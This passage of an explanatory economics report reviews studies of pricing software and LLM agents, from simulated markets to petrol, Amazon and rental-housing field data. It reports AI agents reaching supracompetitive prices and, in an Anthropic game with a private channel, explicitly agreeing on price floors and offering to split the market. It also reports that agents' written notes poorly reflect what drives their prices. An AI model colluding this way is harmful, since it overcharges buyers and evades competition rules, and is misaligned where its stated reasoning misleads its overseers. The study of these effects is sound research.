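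The researchers ran the experiment 21 times with each of two instruction texts. Both texts make long-run profit the top priority and tell the agent to explore many pricing strategies. The first, here called the profit text, adds only a reminder not to take actions that "undermine profitability". The second, the undercutting text, allows risky or aggressive experiments, mentions that pricing below the competitor usually brings more sales, and tells the agent to settle on a strategy only once it is confident. Neither text mentions price wars, retaliation or cooperation.

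Over the last 50 periods, prices were above the competitive level with both texts. With the undercutting text, the average price was 1.69 and each seller earned about 28.6 per period, compared with 22.3 under competition and 33.8 under monopoly. The profit gain index was therefore about 0.55. The profit text led to much higher prices, some above the monopoly price, and profits close to the monopoly level.

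The undercutting text lowered prices because of what it emphasised, not because it told the agent anything new about demand. When Fish and colleagues asked new agents whether pricing below a competitor usually sells more, the agents said yes in 20 out of 20 trials with either text. Asker and colleagues had found that giving simpler learning programs this kind of information about demand does lower their prices.

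The effect of an instruction is hard to predict. In theory, sellers who care less about the future should collude less, so Fish and colleagues rewrote the instruction about undercutting to say that earlier profit is always preferable to later profit. The average price barely changed, from 1.689 to 1.685, but the agents' plans were 1.7 times as likely to mention price wars as before. The researchers speculate that any mention of the future, even one meant to reduce its importance, leads the model to write more about the future.

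Asking the model doesn't help much either. When the researchers asked ChatGPT in October 2024 whether it would lead a seller into collusion, the answer was no. A careful seller could get the same assurance and still end up with supracompetitive prices.

The high prices also appeared when demand fluctuated at random and when one seller's product was better than the other's. They appeared again in February 2026, when Fish and colleagues ran the profit text 21 times with GPT-5.2, a newer model, set to a high level of reasoning. The average price was 1.79 and the median 1.72. The average profit of 27.2 gives an index of about 0.43, and the median profit of 29.2 gives about 0.60. These profits are lower than GPT-4's with the same text but well above the competitive level.

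The wording of the instructions mattered even more in a simulated auction. Two agents repeatedly bid for an item worth the same to both, and the highest bidder won and paid its own bid. Competition should push both bids up to the item's full value and leave no profit. Agents told that lower bids mean lower payments each made an average profit of 11.5 percent of the item's value. Agents told that higher bids win more often each averaged 0.6 percent, so they showed almost no sign of collusion.

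### Do the agents hold back to avoid a price war?

The agents write down their plans, so researchers can search the plans for a motive. The plans from the 42 runs contain 88,419 sentences. Only 239 of them mention a price war, and 221 of those are about avoiding one. About 60 percent of the 221 come from runs with the profit text, where prices were higher.

The reasons a model gives for a price may not be what determined it, so Fish and colleagues tested whether changing the reasons changed the price. They reset a finished run to just before a given period, replaced the agent's plans with a single sentence advising it to avoid a price war, deleted its insights, and had the model set the price again. They did this with three such sentences, for both agents in every run, in each of periods 2 to 13, which gave 3,024 new prices.

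The new prices were on average 0.039 higher than the originals, or a little under 5 percent of a monopolist's markup. The same procedure with sentences about undercutting lowered prices by 0.038, so the content of the sentence clearly mattered, and the increase was not simply an effect of deleting the insights. The warning about price wars raised prices by 0.058 in runs with the undercutting text but by only 0.020 in runs with the profit text. Fish and colleagues infer that agents with the profit text were already inclined to avoid price wars, even when their plans did not mention them.

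The test shows that the written plans influence the price, but not that fear of price wars accounts for most of the gap between 1.47 and the prices the agents charged. One implanted sentence changed the next price by a few cents, and the test did not measure how such changes would add up over 300 periods.

### Retaliation in the price data

Reward-punishment strategies should also be detectable in the prices. Fish and colleagues used periods 101 to 300 to estimate how an agent's price depends on its own and its rival's prices in the previous period.

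| | Profit text | Undercutting text |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on own previous price | 0.48 | 0.28 |
| Weight on rival's previous price | 0.10 | 0.02 |

If the rival charges 10 cents less, an agent with the profit text charges about 1 cent less in the next period. Roughly half of that reduction carries over from each period to the next. With the undercutting text, the response is about a fifth of a cent, which is barely distinguishable from zero. The agents that charged more also responded more strongly and for longer, as one would expect if the threat of punishment kept prices high.

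But a punishment of 1 cent for a 10-cent cut is very mild, much milder than the retaliation by Calvano and colleagues' Q-learning programs. The evidence is also weaker than theirs, because they forced a program to cut its price, while the regression uses prices that both agents chose freely. A similar pattern would appear if both agents lowered their prices at about the same time for some common reason. It is therefore less certain that GPT-4 agents collude in the strict sense than that they charge too much.

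### Agents that can talk to each other

None of these experiments let the agents send each other messages. Fish and colleagues point to an experiment by the company Andon Labs in which agents could communicate and did so to collude. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, compared the two situations directly in a pricing game described in *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026). The game had three to eight agents, each of which had the same wholesale cost and aimed to maximise its own profit.

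When the agents had a private channel, they began to collude almost at once. In the first round, one wrote that "a price war just burns everyone's margin" and offered to divide the market into niches. By the third round, the agents had explicitly agreed on price floors. This would be explicit collusion if human managers had exchanged the messages, so it is not evidence about whether agents can reach high prices tacitly.

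In a second version, the agents had no direct way to communicate but could see each other's prices on a public listings board. They matched prices to the penny, and Anthropic concludes that they still colluded. This version does concern tacit collusion, but the account is too brief to support that conclusion because it omits the number of runs, the models, the instructions, the prices and a competitive benchmark.

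The missing price level is the most serious gap. If sellers with the same cost offer identical products, competition also leads them to the same price, just above cost. With a wholesale cost of 10, matching prices would indicate fierce competition at 10.01 but not at 15. The agents may also have chosen the same price because they were alike. In another of Anthropic's experiments, 18 of 30 agents running on one model independently gave their piece of a software project the same name.

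### Sellers that differ in patience or data

Real competitors would seldom use the same model, instructions and data. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, tested what happens when sellers differ in one respect at a time. They used the two-seller market of Calvano and colleagues and a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, which they could run on their own computers. The sellers could not communicate. Each combination was run ten times for up to 1,000 periods, ending early if the sellers' prices stayed within 5 percent of each other for 100 periods.

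The instructions stated the discount factor as a number. Two patient agents, with a discount factor of 0.95, settled at an average price of 1.80, which is 22 percent above the competitive price. Two agents with a discount factor of 0, which were meant to maximize only current profit, settled at the competitive price of 1.47. In contrast, the agents studied by Fish and colleagues ignored a general instruction to prefer earlier profit, perhaps because it was much weaker than an explicit zero.

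When one agent was patient and the other was not, the price was 1.62, 10 percent above the competitive level. In theory it should have fallen to that level, because a reward-punishment strategy works only if every seller values future profit enough. The patient agent charged slightly more than the impatient one and, judging by its written reasoning, avoided going lower to prevent a price war.

Unequal data had a similar effect. A seller that cannot see its rival's prices may fail to notice an undercut, so the rival has less to fear. Keppo and colleagues work out how much more patience this requires. In the invented example with profits of 50 for high prices, 90 for undercutting and 20 for a price war, suppose the other seller notices an undercut with probability ρ. High prices then hold if

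δ ≥ 40 / (40 + 30ρ).

This gives a minimum discount factor of 0.57 if detection is certain and about 0.73 if it succeeds half the time. If the other seller never notices, no discount factor below 1 is high enough.

In the experiment, one agent saw both sellers' past prices and the other saw only its own. The average price was 1.58, or 7 percent above the competitive level. In a typical run, the less-informed agent charged a steady 1.60. The better-informed agent learned that it could charge 1.55 without any response from its rival, so it had an incentive to keep undercutting.

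Keppo and colleagues also paired the language model with a Q-learning program that had already trained against a copy of itself. The pair never settled, and at the end of the run the lower of the two prices was only 2 percent above the competitive level, or 8 percent if the Q-learning program was still updating its table. The researchers' explanation is that the Q-learning program cannot interpret the language model's signals of cooperation. A simpler explanation may be that a trained Q-learning program loses most of its excess profit against any unfamiliar opponent, even another Q-learning program, as Calvano and colleagues had found.

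Differences between sellers did not always keep prices down. When a model with 32 billion parameters competed against one with 14 billion, prices took more than twice as long to settle but ended at 1.78, almost as high as with two large models.

The results for GPT-5-mini, a newer model from OpenAI, also fit the word "fragility" poorly. Keppo and colleagues ran each combination five times.

| GPT-5-mini agents | Average price |
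|---|---|
| Two patient sellers with equal data | 2.31 |
| One patient, one impatient | 2.00 |
| Both patient, unequal data | 2.09 |

Differences between the sellers lowered the price here too, but all three averages are above the monopoly price of 1.92. According to the demand formula, if both sellers charge 2.31, they earn only slightly more than under competition, because so many customers buy nothing. If both charge 2.00, they earn almost the full monopoly profit. A difference in patience therefore brought these agents' prices closer to what a well-informed cartel would choose.

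### More than two sellers

Keppo and colleagues report that additional sellers eventually break up collusion. With three patient DeepSeek agents, the price rose to 2.00. With four, it settled at 1.63 after more than 500 periods. With five, prices had not settled after 1,000 periods, and the lowest price at that point averaged 1.51.

They compared all of these prices with 1.47, the competitive price for two sellers, but the competitive price in this market falls as the number of sellers grows. It is about 1.37 for three sellers, 1.33 for four and about 1.31 for five. The figure for four sellers comes from *Who Leads and Who Collects*, which reports it for a market with the same costs and demand, and the other two come from solving the same equations. Using 1.47 for more than two sellers therefore considerably understates how high their prices were relative to the competitive level.

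| Sellers | Price reached | Above the two-seller benchmark, as reported | Above the benchmark for that number of sellers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.80 | 22% | 22% |
| 3 | 2.00 | 36% | 46% |
| 4 | 1.63 | 11% | 23% |
| 5 | 1.51 (lowest price at the end) | 3% | 15% |

Three agents reached the full monopoly price for a market of their size, although the rule of thumb from experiments with people is that tacit collusion is rare with three sellers. Four agents overcharged by about as much as two did, relative to the competitive price. Keppo and colleagues identify sustained collusion by whether sellers settle on a common price. Five agents did not, but they still charged well above the competitive price.

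### Four sellers running four different models

In these tests, the sellers' models mostly came from one developer. *Who Leads and Who Collects* reports the most thorough experiment so far on markets with models from several developers. The experiment uses the cheapest model from each of four developers: Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5 nano, and a DeepSeek model. Each model ran at its lowest reasoning setting. Four sellers competed for 200 periods without communicating, and every market ran 20 times. The instructions were a shortened form of the profit text.

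The competitive price in this market is 1.33 and the monopoly price is 2.05. The results below are averages over the last 50 periods. A run counts as settled if prices hardly changed during those periods.

| Models of the four sellers | Profit gain index | Average price | Settled runs, of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 0.79 | 1.91 | 19 |
| Four Gemini | 0.72 | 2.29 | 19 |
| Four DeepSeek | 0.24 | 1.51 | 14 |
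| Four GPT | −0.15 | 2.62 | 0 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 0.92 | 2.08 | 20 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 0.73 | 1.82 | 14 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 0.33 | 1.56 | 16 |
| Two Gemini, two GPT | 0.35 | 2.06 | 1 |
| Two Claude, two GPT | −0.04 | 1.55 | 3 |
| Two DeepSeek, two GPT | −0.11 | 1.55 | 2 |
| One of each | 0.02 | 1.41 | 5 |

Changing only the model moved the index from almost 0.8 to below zero. GPT-5 nano's index was low because in most runs its prices drifted far above the monopoly price until many customers stopped buying, not because it competed. Buyers were worse off than under a successful cartel, and the sellers gained nothing. The high prices of GPT-5-mini in the experiments of Keppo and colleagues look like a milder version of the same failure. GPT-5.2, with far more reasoning, did not make this mistake on average, so the result for GPT-5 nano should not be taken as typical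 of OpenAI's models. The results for the other three developers call for the same caution, since each was represented by one cheap model.

Mixing models did not reliably lower prices. The index averaged 0.31 across mixed markets and 0.40 across single-model markets, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Two Gemini and two Claude agents did better than four of either. The market with one of each model came closest to competition, and the paper describes it as significantly less collusive than the average single-model market. That result is significant only when tested alone. After the paper's correction for testing seven mixtures, none of the individual effects of mixing is statistically significant.

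According to the literature review in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) found that, among pairs of agents that chose quantities instead of prices, pairs from different developers colluded about as much as pairs running the same model. A regulator therefore could not count on variety among models to keep prices down.

Every market without GPT settled in at least 14 of 20 runs, while no market with GPT settled in more than 5. Two erratic sellers were enough to keep prices changing across the whole market.

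### Why these agents do not undercut

*Who Leads and Who Collects* reports that Gemini agents opened at exactly 3.00 and Claude agents at exactly 2.50, in all 220 cases for each model. Both prices are above the monopoly price, so prices usually fell over the first 30 periods as the agents responded to each other. After that, Gemini and Claude agents almost stopped changing their prices. In four of the 20 markets with only Gemini agents, the price stayed at 3.00 throughout, which left each seller with less than half the competitive profit. The agents' notes described this as a stable cooperative equilibrium.

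In the first 30 periods, Gemini and Claude agents responded to a new undercut by cutting their own price about half the time. Once a market had settled, Gemini agents did so only 22 percent of the time and Claude agents 18 percent. This is hard to reconcile with a reward-punishment strategy, which depends on a continuing threat of retaliation. If all four sellers charge the monopoly price and one cuts to 1.50, its profit rises from 0.20 to 0.34 per period for as long as the others do nothing. Most of the undercuts in the data were probably much smaller, and a large one might have provoked a stronger reaction. But on this evidence, prices stayed high mainly because the agents stopped searching for more profitable prices, and a firm whose software kept searching could have gained by undercutting them.

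The agents' notes are a poor guide to their prices. DeepSeek agents mentioned price wars in 53 percent of periods, far more often than the others, yet markets with only DeepSeek agents had much lower prices than those with only Claude or Gemini agents. In the experiment by Fish and colleagues, mentions of price wars were associated with higher prices. Mentions of collusion are no better a guide. Words such as "collude" appeared in over a fifth of the notes by Gemini and Claude agents and in a third of those by DeepSeek agents, but almost never in those by GPT agents, which charged the most.

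### Who leads prices up and who profits

In the mixed markets, Gemini did most to raise the price but earned less from it than Claude or DeepSeek. Its price started highest and, after falling, settled highest. Its competitors settled a few cents lower, which won them more of the customers at nearly the same margin, and Gemini seldom responded. DeepSeek earned the most, followed by Claude, Gemini and GPT, and this order held in every pairing.

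The agents developed this pattern without being assigned roles. Economists know it from human markets. In the theory of price leadership, the firms that keep a price high have to accept lower sales, while firms that price just below them sell more and each earn more profit.

Two of the earlier experiments fit the same description. When Fish and colleagues gave one GPT-4 agent the profit text and the other the undercutting text, both charged supracompetitive prices. The agent with the profit text charged more and earned less than its rival, but it charged less than it would have against an agent with the same text, so its competitor's instructions also affected its price. When large and small DeepSeek models competed, Keppo and colleagues describe the large model as the leader because it set a steady price early on. But in the run they examine most closely, it would be the follower under the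 definition used for Gemini, because it charged less than the small model on average over the first 344 periods (1.82 against 1.89) and later deliberately priced slightly below it.

The firm whose agent raised the price may not be the firm that gained the most, which matters when assigning responsibility. A firm could even profit from a rival's agent raising prices while its own agent charges slightly less and gives little cause for suspicion.

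### Instructions tuned for profit

People wrote the instructions in these experiments, but firms increasingly let software improve such instructions. Tian (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents*, studied how this affects prices. Two GPT-5.2 agents competed in four simulated markets for 30 periods each, without communicating. Another language model then read the records and rewrote the agents' shared instructions to increase total profit. It was not allowed to mention specific prices or use the text as a secret channel. Tian repeated this for three rounds.

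The agents already charged supracompetitive prices before any tuning. Total profit did not change significantly over the three rounds, so there is little reason to think that buyers paid much more than before. But prices became steadier, the two sellers' profits became more equal, and each seller's profit moved closer to the monopoly level (p = 0.03). The agents behaved similarly in four markets that were not used in the tuning.

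The final instructions never tell the agents to cooperate. They advise each seller to think about its price relative to the competitor's and to avoid both ties and being the most expensive. An earlier version also recommended raising prices when competitors did. Tian interprets this advice as tacit coordination, because stable price gaps let both sellers raise their prices in parallel, though a manager would see it as ordinary business advice.

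The experiment differs from normal competition because both sellers used the same text, which the software tuned for their combined profit. Independent rivals would each tune their own text for their own profit, and might well undercut each other more. However, if a supplier that serves both sellers tests several default instructions and keeps the one that makes its customers the most money overall, it is doing roughly what Tian's software did.

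## Evidence from markets where firms adopted pricing software

Researchers studying a real market usually see little more than prices, whereas in a simulated market they choose the programs, read their instructions and calculate the competitive price. Firms seldom announce that they have bought pricing software. In *Identifying Algorithmic Pricing Technology Adoption in Retail Gasoline Markets*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2022) give this as a key reason why evidence linking such software to higher prices was missing for so long.

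Even when researchers know which firms adopted pricing software, comparing them with other firms can mislead, because well-run firms may be more likely to buy the software and would have earned more anyway. If the software does raise margins, it may do so by improving demand forecasts rather than by weakening competition. Field studies mostly report changes in prices or margins rather than a profit gain index, because nobody can observe the competitive price directly.

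### Petrol stations in Germany

Since 2013, German petrol stations have had to report every price change in real time to a public authority, which passes the prices on to websites and apps. This gives researchers an unusually complete record. It also lets every station see its rivals' prices, which is one of the conditions for tacit collusion. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021) used the prices of all stations from January 2016 to December 2018. According to trade publications, pricing software became widely available in Germany in 2017.

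The researchers inferred which stations had adopted pricing software from three features of their pricing: how often a station changed its price in a day, by how much on average, and how quickly it responded to a rival. For each feature, they looked for the week when the station's behaviour changed most sharply. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these changes fell within four weeks of each other. About 30 percent of stations met this test, most of them in mid-2017.

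This method detects changes in pricing behaviour rather than purchases of software. It misses a station that bought the software and went on pricing as before, and it could include one whose new manager started changing prices more often by hand. The breaks cluster in mid-2017, so such false positives are unlikely to make up most of the identified adopters.

Stations that adopt pricing software may differ from those that don't, so Assad and colleagues predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted. A brand's headquarters can subsidise the software or train staff, and its decision to do so is unlikely to depend on conditions at any one station.

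Adoption raised a station's margin, the gap between its retail price and the wholesale price, by about 0.8 cents per litre, or 9 percent. But margins did not change significantly at stations with no competitor in their ZIP code. Better forecasts of demand or wholesale prices should have helped those stations too, so the difference suggests that the software affected competition.

Markets with exactly two stations provide a sharper test. Average margins did not change where only one station adopted, but where both did, margins were 3.2 cents per litre, or about 38 percent, higher than in markets where neither had. Another draft of the study gives the increase as 28 percent, so its size is less certain than the overall pattern. In the published version, Assad and colleagues (2024) report that margins in three-station markets also rose only if all three stations adopted.

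### Why margins took a year to rise

The margins began to rise only about a year after both stations had adopted the software. A fixed rule for responding to rivals should affect prices soon after a firm switches it on, but a learning program needs time to learn that undercutting is unprofitable. Assad and colleagues therefore interpret the delay as evidence that the programs learned to collude tacitly.

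Other changes in the stations' behaviour fit this interpretation. Once both stations in a market had adopted the software, each became more likely to respond to a price cut by immediately cutting its own price, but no more likely to follow an increase. The more expensive station also became less likely to undercut the cheaper one. These changes appeared at about the same time as the higher margins, as they would if the stations had come to expect retaliation.

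The timing doesn't match the best-known simulations, though. The Q-learning programs of Calvano and colleagues would have needed almost a century of hourly repricing to settle. If the stations' software learned to collude, either it learned much faster than those programs or its supplier had trained it beforehand. The fastest program in Frick's comparison would have been quick enough, but it never learned to punish price cuts.

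People can also take a year to change what they do. Station managers may have overruled the software at first and trusted it later. Suppliers may have updated it, or firms may have changed its settings after seeing the first results. A manager who notices that competitors match every discount within minutes may simply stop offering discounts, in which case the manager did the learning and the software only made the pattern obvious. Nobody can tell from the price data which of these happened, but the answer matters for responsibility. If a manager or supplier changed the settings, an investigator could examine that decision. In a later summary for competition lawyers, Clark and Ershov, who co-wrote the study, say only that adoption "may have softened competition".

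### Amazon sellers and price resets

Pricing software at first lowered prices on Amazon. In *Algorithmic Pricing, Price Wars, and Tacit Collusion*, Musolff studied sellers who began using repricing tools, which automatically adjust a price in response to competitors' prices. These sellers cut their own prices by about 17 percent, and market prices fell by about 10 percent. If several programs are each set to offer the lowest price, they start a price war and keep undercutting one another for longer than human managers would.

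The suppliers of these tools responded by developing "resetting" strategies, which regularly raise a seller's price in the hope that competitors will follow. An invented example shows why competitors often do. Two sellers' programs each charge 10 cents less than the other, but never less than $12, so the price soon falls to $12. One program then resets its price to $20. The other, still undercutting by 10 cents, raises its price to $19.90, and prices start falling again. The second seller set its program only to undercut, but the program still follows the increase, and the average price over the cycle is about $16 instead of $12.

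Musolff found that after a seller adopted a resetting strategy in a market with fewer than six serious competitors, both the competitors' prices and the overall market price eventually rose by 11.4 percent. Ezrachi and Stucke had suggested that algorithms might extend tacit collusion to markets of about this size.

Economists have long called this pattern of gradual undercutting and sudden increases an Edgeworth cycle. The usual theory assumes that sellers choose each price as they go. A model in which they choose a pricing rule and leave it to run fits Musolff's data better, and it predicts that the average price over the cycle will be the monopoly price. This could happen if resetting spread, but price cycles were still fairly rare on Amazon, even among products with at least one seller using a repricing tool.

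Suppliers designed resetting to raise prices, and sellers chose to use it. The programs didn't discover it by trial and error, so the resulting increases fall outside the definition of autonomous algorithmic collusion, even though the competitors who followed may not have intended to raise their prices.

In *Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms*, Zhao and Berman simulated learning programs that choose both prices and advertising, using Amazon data to make the market realistic. In slides on the project, Zhao concludes that such programs can benefit consumers who consider only a few products, and reports supporting evidence from actual Amazon prices. That evidence is indirect, because the use of algorithms is inferred from correlations between prices.

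### How speed and commitment raise prices

Resetting is designed to raise prices, but ordinary repricing rules can raise them too. *Competition in Pricing Algorithms* (Brown and MacKay, 2023) uses a model to show how this can happen when sellers reprice at different speeds and choose rules that respond to rivals' prices.

Suppose two sellers have no costs, and each sells 12 − 2 × its own price + its rival's price. If they set prices at the same time, each charges 4 and earns 32. A monopolist who owned both would charge 6 for each product and earn 36 on each.

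Now suppose seller A changes its price once a week, while seller B's software responds to A within minutes. If A charges a, B's profit is highest at a price of 3 + a/4. A knows this, so it expects to sell 12 − 2a + (3 + a/4) = 15 − 1.75a. Its profit is highest at a = 15/3.5, or about 4.29, and B then charges about 4.07. Both prices are above the competitive level of 4. A raises its price because it knows B will respond by raising its own a little, so A will lose fewer customers than if B's price stayed the same. A earns 32.1, while B, the faster seller, earns 33.2 at its lower price.

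Commitment can raise prices much further. Suppose B sets its software to match A's price and doesn't change the setting. A now expects to sell 12 − a units at price a, so it charges 6, the monopoly price. B could earn more that week by undercutting A, but its software only matches A's price. Tacit collusion normally requires sellers to remember past prices and care about profit beyond the current week, but this outcome requires neither.

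Brown and MacKay treat automatic matching as competition, because each seller pursues its own profit and no strategy depends on what anyone did in the past. One could argue instead that it is a form of punishment, since it takes away the benefit of a price cut. *Dynamic Pricing Algorithms, Consumer Harm, and Regulatory Response* (2022), which MacKay co-wrote, argues that such algorithms harm consumers even in competitive markets, through features that large retailers such as Amazon and Walmart already use.

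The field evidence for this mechanism is partial. Brown and MacKay collected frequent price data on allergy medicines from the five largest online retailers of these products. They found that some retailers could change prices more often than others and respond automatically to rivals. They estimated the effect on price levels using a model, in which unequal technology raised prices at all five retailers.

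Sellers can buy this kind of advantage cheaply. In a letter to the UK's Competition and Markets Authority, MacKay and Brown describe a supplier that charges $249 a month to respond to competitors "in 90 seconds" and $79 a month for hourly repricing. Two competitors could use the same supplier and still reprice at different speeds because one chose the cheaper plan.

Unequal speed doesn't explain the German results well. If it were the main cause, margins should have risen at least slightly where only one of two stations adopted the software, but Assad and colleagues found no change there. The increase in the example above is small, though, and a similar one might be hard to detect. Matching rules could explain more, since two stations that both match every price cut would behave much as the adopters did, but the year's delay would still need an explanation.

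### Rental software in the United States

In the American rental market, researchers had better information on who used the software. In *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, Calder-Wang and Kim (2026) collected the names of adopters from conference surveys, press releases and social media. They combined these with yearly data on rents and occupancy for apartment buildings in 50 metropolitan areas from 2005 to 2019. By 2019, about a quarter of the buildings used pricing software.

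Until 2017, the two dominant rent-pricing products were RealPage's YieldStar and a competitor's Lease Rent Options (LRO). RealPage bought LRO in December 2017, and its software later became the subject of several antitrust cases. The software recommends rents to property managers, who reportedly accept 80 to 90 percent of the recommendations.

Calder-Wang and Kim compare two possible effects of pricing software on rents. The software could help landlords respond faster to changes in demand, which would lower rents in a recession and raise them in a boom. Or it could recommend the rents that maximise its users' joint profit, which would raise rents at all times. They call the second effect "coordination", but use the word only to describe prices, without claiming that anyone made an agreement.

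Rents during the recession are clear evidence of the first effect. In 2009, adopters charged about 3.8 percent less than comparable landlords without the software, which coordination cannot explain. In 2015, during the recovery, they charged about 2.7 percent more and had slightly more empty apartments. Either effect could explain those higher rents.

Calder-Wang and Kim compared neighbourhoods where different shares of apartments used the same pricing software. Where that share was 10 percentage points higher, adopters' rents were 0.4 percent higher for YieldStar and 0.7 percent higher for LRO, and their occupancy was about half a percentage point lower. Strong local demand is a poor explanation because it would have raised both rents and occupancy. Differences in costs between neighbourhoods could still produce this pattern.

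Their main test therefore estimates costs as well, in three steps:

1. They estimated from renters' choices in ten cities how demand responds to rent. If one building raises its rent by 1 percent, it loses about 3 percent of its tenants. If all the buildings in the data do so together, they lose about 1.3 percent.
2. They calculated the markup that landlords would choose if each maximised its own profit, and the markup if all users of the same software maximised their joint profit. Subtracting each markup from the actual rent gives two different estimates of a landlord's costs.
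3. They checked which estimates looked more like real costs. A building's costs should not depend on how many similar buildings compete with it, for example, although its markup should.

Before the acquisition, a model in which users of the same software maximised their joint profits fitted the data better than one in which each maximised its own. There was no significant evidence of coordination between YieldStar users and LRO users. For 2018 and 2019, after the acquisition, the test could not distinguish full coordination from no coordination, perhaps because RealPage continued to run the two products separately.

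The estimated effect of coordination in 2019 was $24.90 per apartment per month, or 1.4 percent of the average rent in the sample. Applied to the 4.2 million apartments that use the software nationwide, that comes to about $105 million a month, or $1.26 billion a year, although Calder-Wang and Kim put the yearly total at $1.5 billion. The estimated effect is the difference between two calculated markups, not an observed overcharge, and it depends heavily on how strongly renters are estimated to respond to rent increases. The Council of Economic Advisers' *The Anticompetitive Costs of Algorithmic Pricing in Rental Housing* (2024) quotes an earlier version of the study, which estimated that a building that raised its rent by 1 percent lost 4.8 percent of its tenants, compared with about 3 percent in the later version.

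The effect may be small because landlords who coordinate win back few of the tenants they lose. In the model, 79 percent of tenants who leave a building in the data move to housing the data don't cover. According to a PYMNTS article based on work by Froeb, Tschantz and Sokol, nearly full buildings also have little room for a rival's former tenants, so a landlord who raises the rent loses fewer tenants to rivals than the usual models assume.

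The rental market also shows that the use of pricing software can be concentrated even when ownership is not. A standard measure of concentration adds up the squares of the market shares, in percent, and reaches 10,000 for a monopoly. The US Department of Justice considers a market highly concentrated above 1,800. In Seattle, the figure is about 2,800 for the use of pricing software but 61 for apartment ownership, so a conventional review of ownership would raise no concern.

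Calder-Wang and Kim never saw the algorithms, so they can only suggest how joint profit maximisation might have arisen. RealPage might have built it into the software. Alternatively, a program that ignores competitors when it estimates demand could underestimate how many tenants a landlord will lose, and so recommend excessive rents by mistake. Running price experiments in many buildings at once could cause a similar error. A deliberate design and a statistical mistake differ greatly in law and morality, but they would produce much the same rents, so an investigator would need access to the software to tell them apart.

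Shared data might raise rents in another way. Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues (2026) point out in *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination* that landlords who learn more about demand from pooled data may change their rents even if each still maximises only its own profit. They try to separate this effect from collusion.

### AI pricing across the economy

These studies each cover a single industry, but Adams, Fang and colleagues looked at firms across the US economy in *The Rise of AI Pricing* (2025). No direct data on adoption exist at that scale, so they used online job advertisements and counted a firm as an adopter if it advertised a job that required AI skills and mentioned pricing. The share of such jobs among all pricing jobs has risen more than tenfold since 2010, as they had reported in an earlier version of the paper.

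Larger and more productive firms were more likely to adopt AI pricing, and adopters' sales, employment and markups grew faster than those of other firms. According to an article from the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City, when the AI share of a firm's pricing jobs rose by one percentage point, its markup grew by an additional 0.3 percent over the sample period, and its employment by nearly 3 percent.

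This is an association, and successful firms may hire more specialists of every kind. The growth in markups doesn't imply collusion either. Adams and colleagues can explain their results with a model of a monopolist that uses AI to learn about its customers and has no rivals to coordinate with. Job advertisements also reveal mainly firms that build their own tools. A landlord who subscribes to YieldStar or an Amazon seller who pays $79 a month for repricing doesn't need to hire anyone, so the measure probably misses many firms that rely on outside suppliers, including those most likely to share a supplier with their competitors.

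### What the field studies support

Prices or margins rose after adoption in German markets with two or three stations, all using the software, and on Amazon where a few sellers faced a resetting strategy. The rental results also suggest an increase for landlords who share a supplier, but that increase is estimated with a model. Software also lowered prices for Amazon buyers when sellers first adopted it and for tenants in the 2009 recession, so adoption alone is not evidence of harm.

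The causes of the increases are much less certain than the increases themselves. Amazon's price resets are the clearest case, and people designed that strategy. The German petrol stations come closest to showing that programs learned to collude without anyone intending it, but this is inferred from a delay and a change in how stations responded to each other. The petrol data end in 2018 and the rental data in 2019, before the language models that Fish and colleagues tested existed, so neither study can show how agents built on such models behave with real customers.

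## Telling coordination from other causes of high prices

Suppose a town needs 100 megawatts of electricity and the power line into it can carry only 70. The plant inside the town has to supply the other 30, so its owner can ask for almost any price up to the legal cap. The price stays high even if every other plant in the country offers its power at cost. An investigator who saw only the electricity bills might suspect a cartel, even though the owner has nobody to coordinate with.

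The transmission line's limited capacity gives the plant owner structural market power, as does scarcity when all the plants together can barely meet demand. Software can also reach high prices because it has failed to learn, as in the spurious collusion that Calvano and colleagues describe. High prices can also result from actual coordination among sellers.

The right response to high prices depends on their cause. A ban on coordination would not help a town that is short of electricity, which needs a second transmission line, another power plant or a lower price cap. If prices are high because a firm's software has failed to learn, the firm is losing money and has a reason to replace the software, provided somebody notices. A competition authority that treated every high price as coordination would punish firms for shortages and software errors.

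### Four power plants in eighteen markets

Seredyński and Tsaousoglou simulated an electricity market to find out whether bidding agents would learn to collude, and how an observer could tell if they did. Four power plants serve a network with seven locations. In each round, every plant's agent submits offers to the grid operator, which accepts the cheapest combination that the power lines can carry. Each location has its own price, roughly the cost of supplying one more megawatt there, based on the submitted offers. Consumers buy the same amount whatever the price.

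Each round, an agent chooses one number, the steepness of its plant's offer curve. If the steepness is zero, the plant offers all its output at cost. If the steepness is 60 and the cost is €20 per megawatt-hour, its offer price at half capacity is €50. After each round, the agent observes its own output and profit and the price at every location, but not the other plants' offers. The agents use neural networks to choose their offers, with random experiments that gradually stop. They learn from 100,000 rounds, which would take more than eleven years at one round an hour.

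The researchers trained the agents in 18 markets, combining three levels of demand, three degrees of difference between the plants' costs, and a network with or without limits on its lines. Together the plants can produce 157 megawatts, and demand never exceeds 96, so any three could serve everyone if the lines allowed it. Without line limits, mark-ups were modest and followed no clear pattern. With line limits, they were much higher and rose as demand increased and as the plants' costs became more alike.

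These mark-ups compare the observed price with the price if every plant offered its power at marginal cost, not with the price in the one-shot equilibrium. The plant in the invented town would charge far more than its cost even in a one-shot equilibrium, so a large mark-up on this scale may involve no supracompetitive price. The agents could also offer above cost but never below it, so their mistakes could only push offers up. An earlier study used the stricter equilibrium benchmark and compared profits with those in every equilibrium of the market, but finding all the equilibria is impractical once the model includes realistic detail.

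Seredyński and Tsaousoglou then looked for the markets where collusion was most plausible. They required prices stable enough to disturb, offers that were not stuck at the upper limit, and at least one agent that could gain in the short run by changing its offer, since otherwise a threat would have nothing to deter. Three markets met these criteria, all with line limits. Two had low demand and medium or large cost differences, and the third had medium demand and large cost differences. The markets with high demand and similar costs, where the pattern of mark-ups suggests the highest prices, were not among them.

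### Forcing one plant to compete

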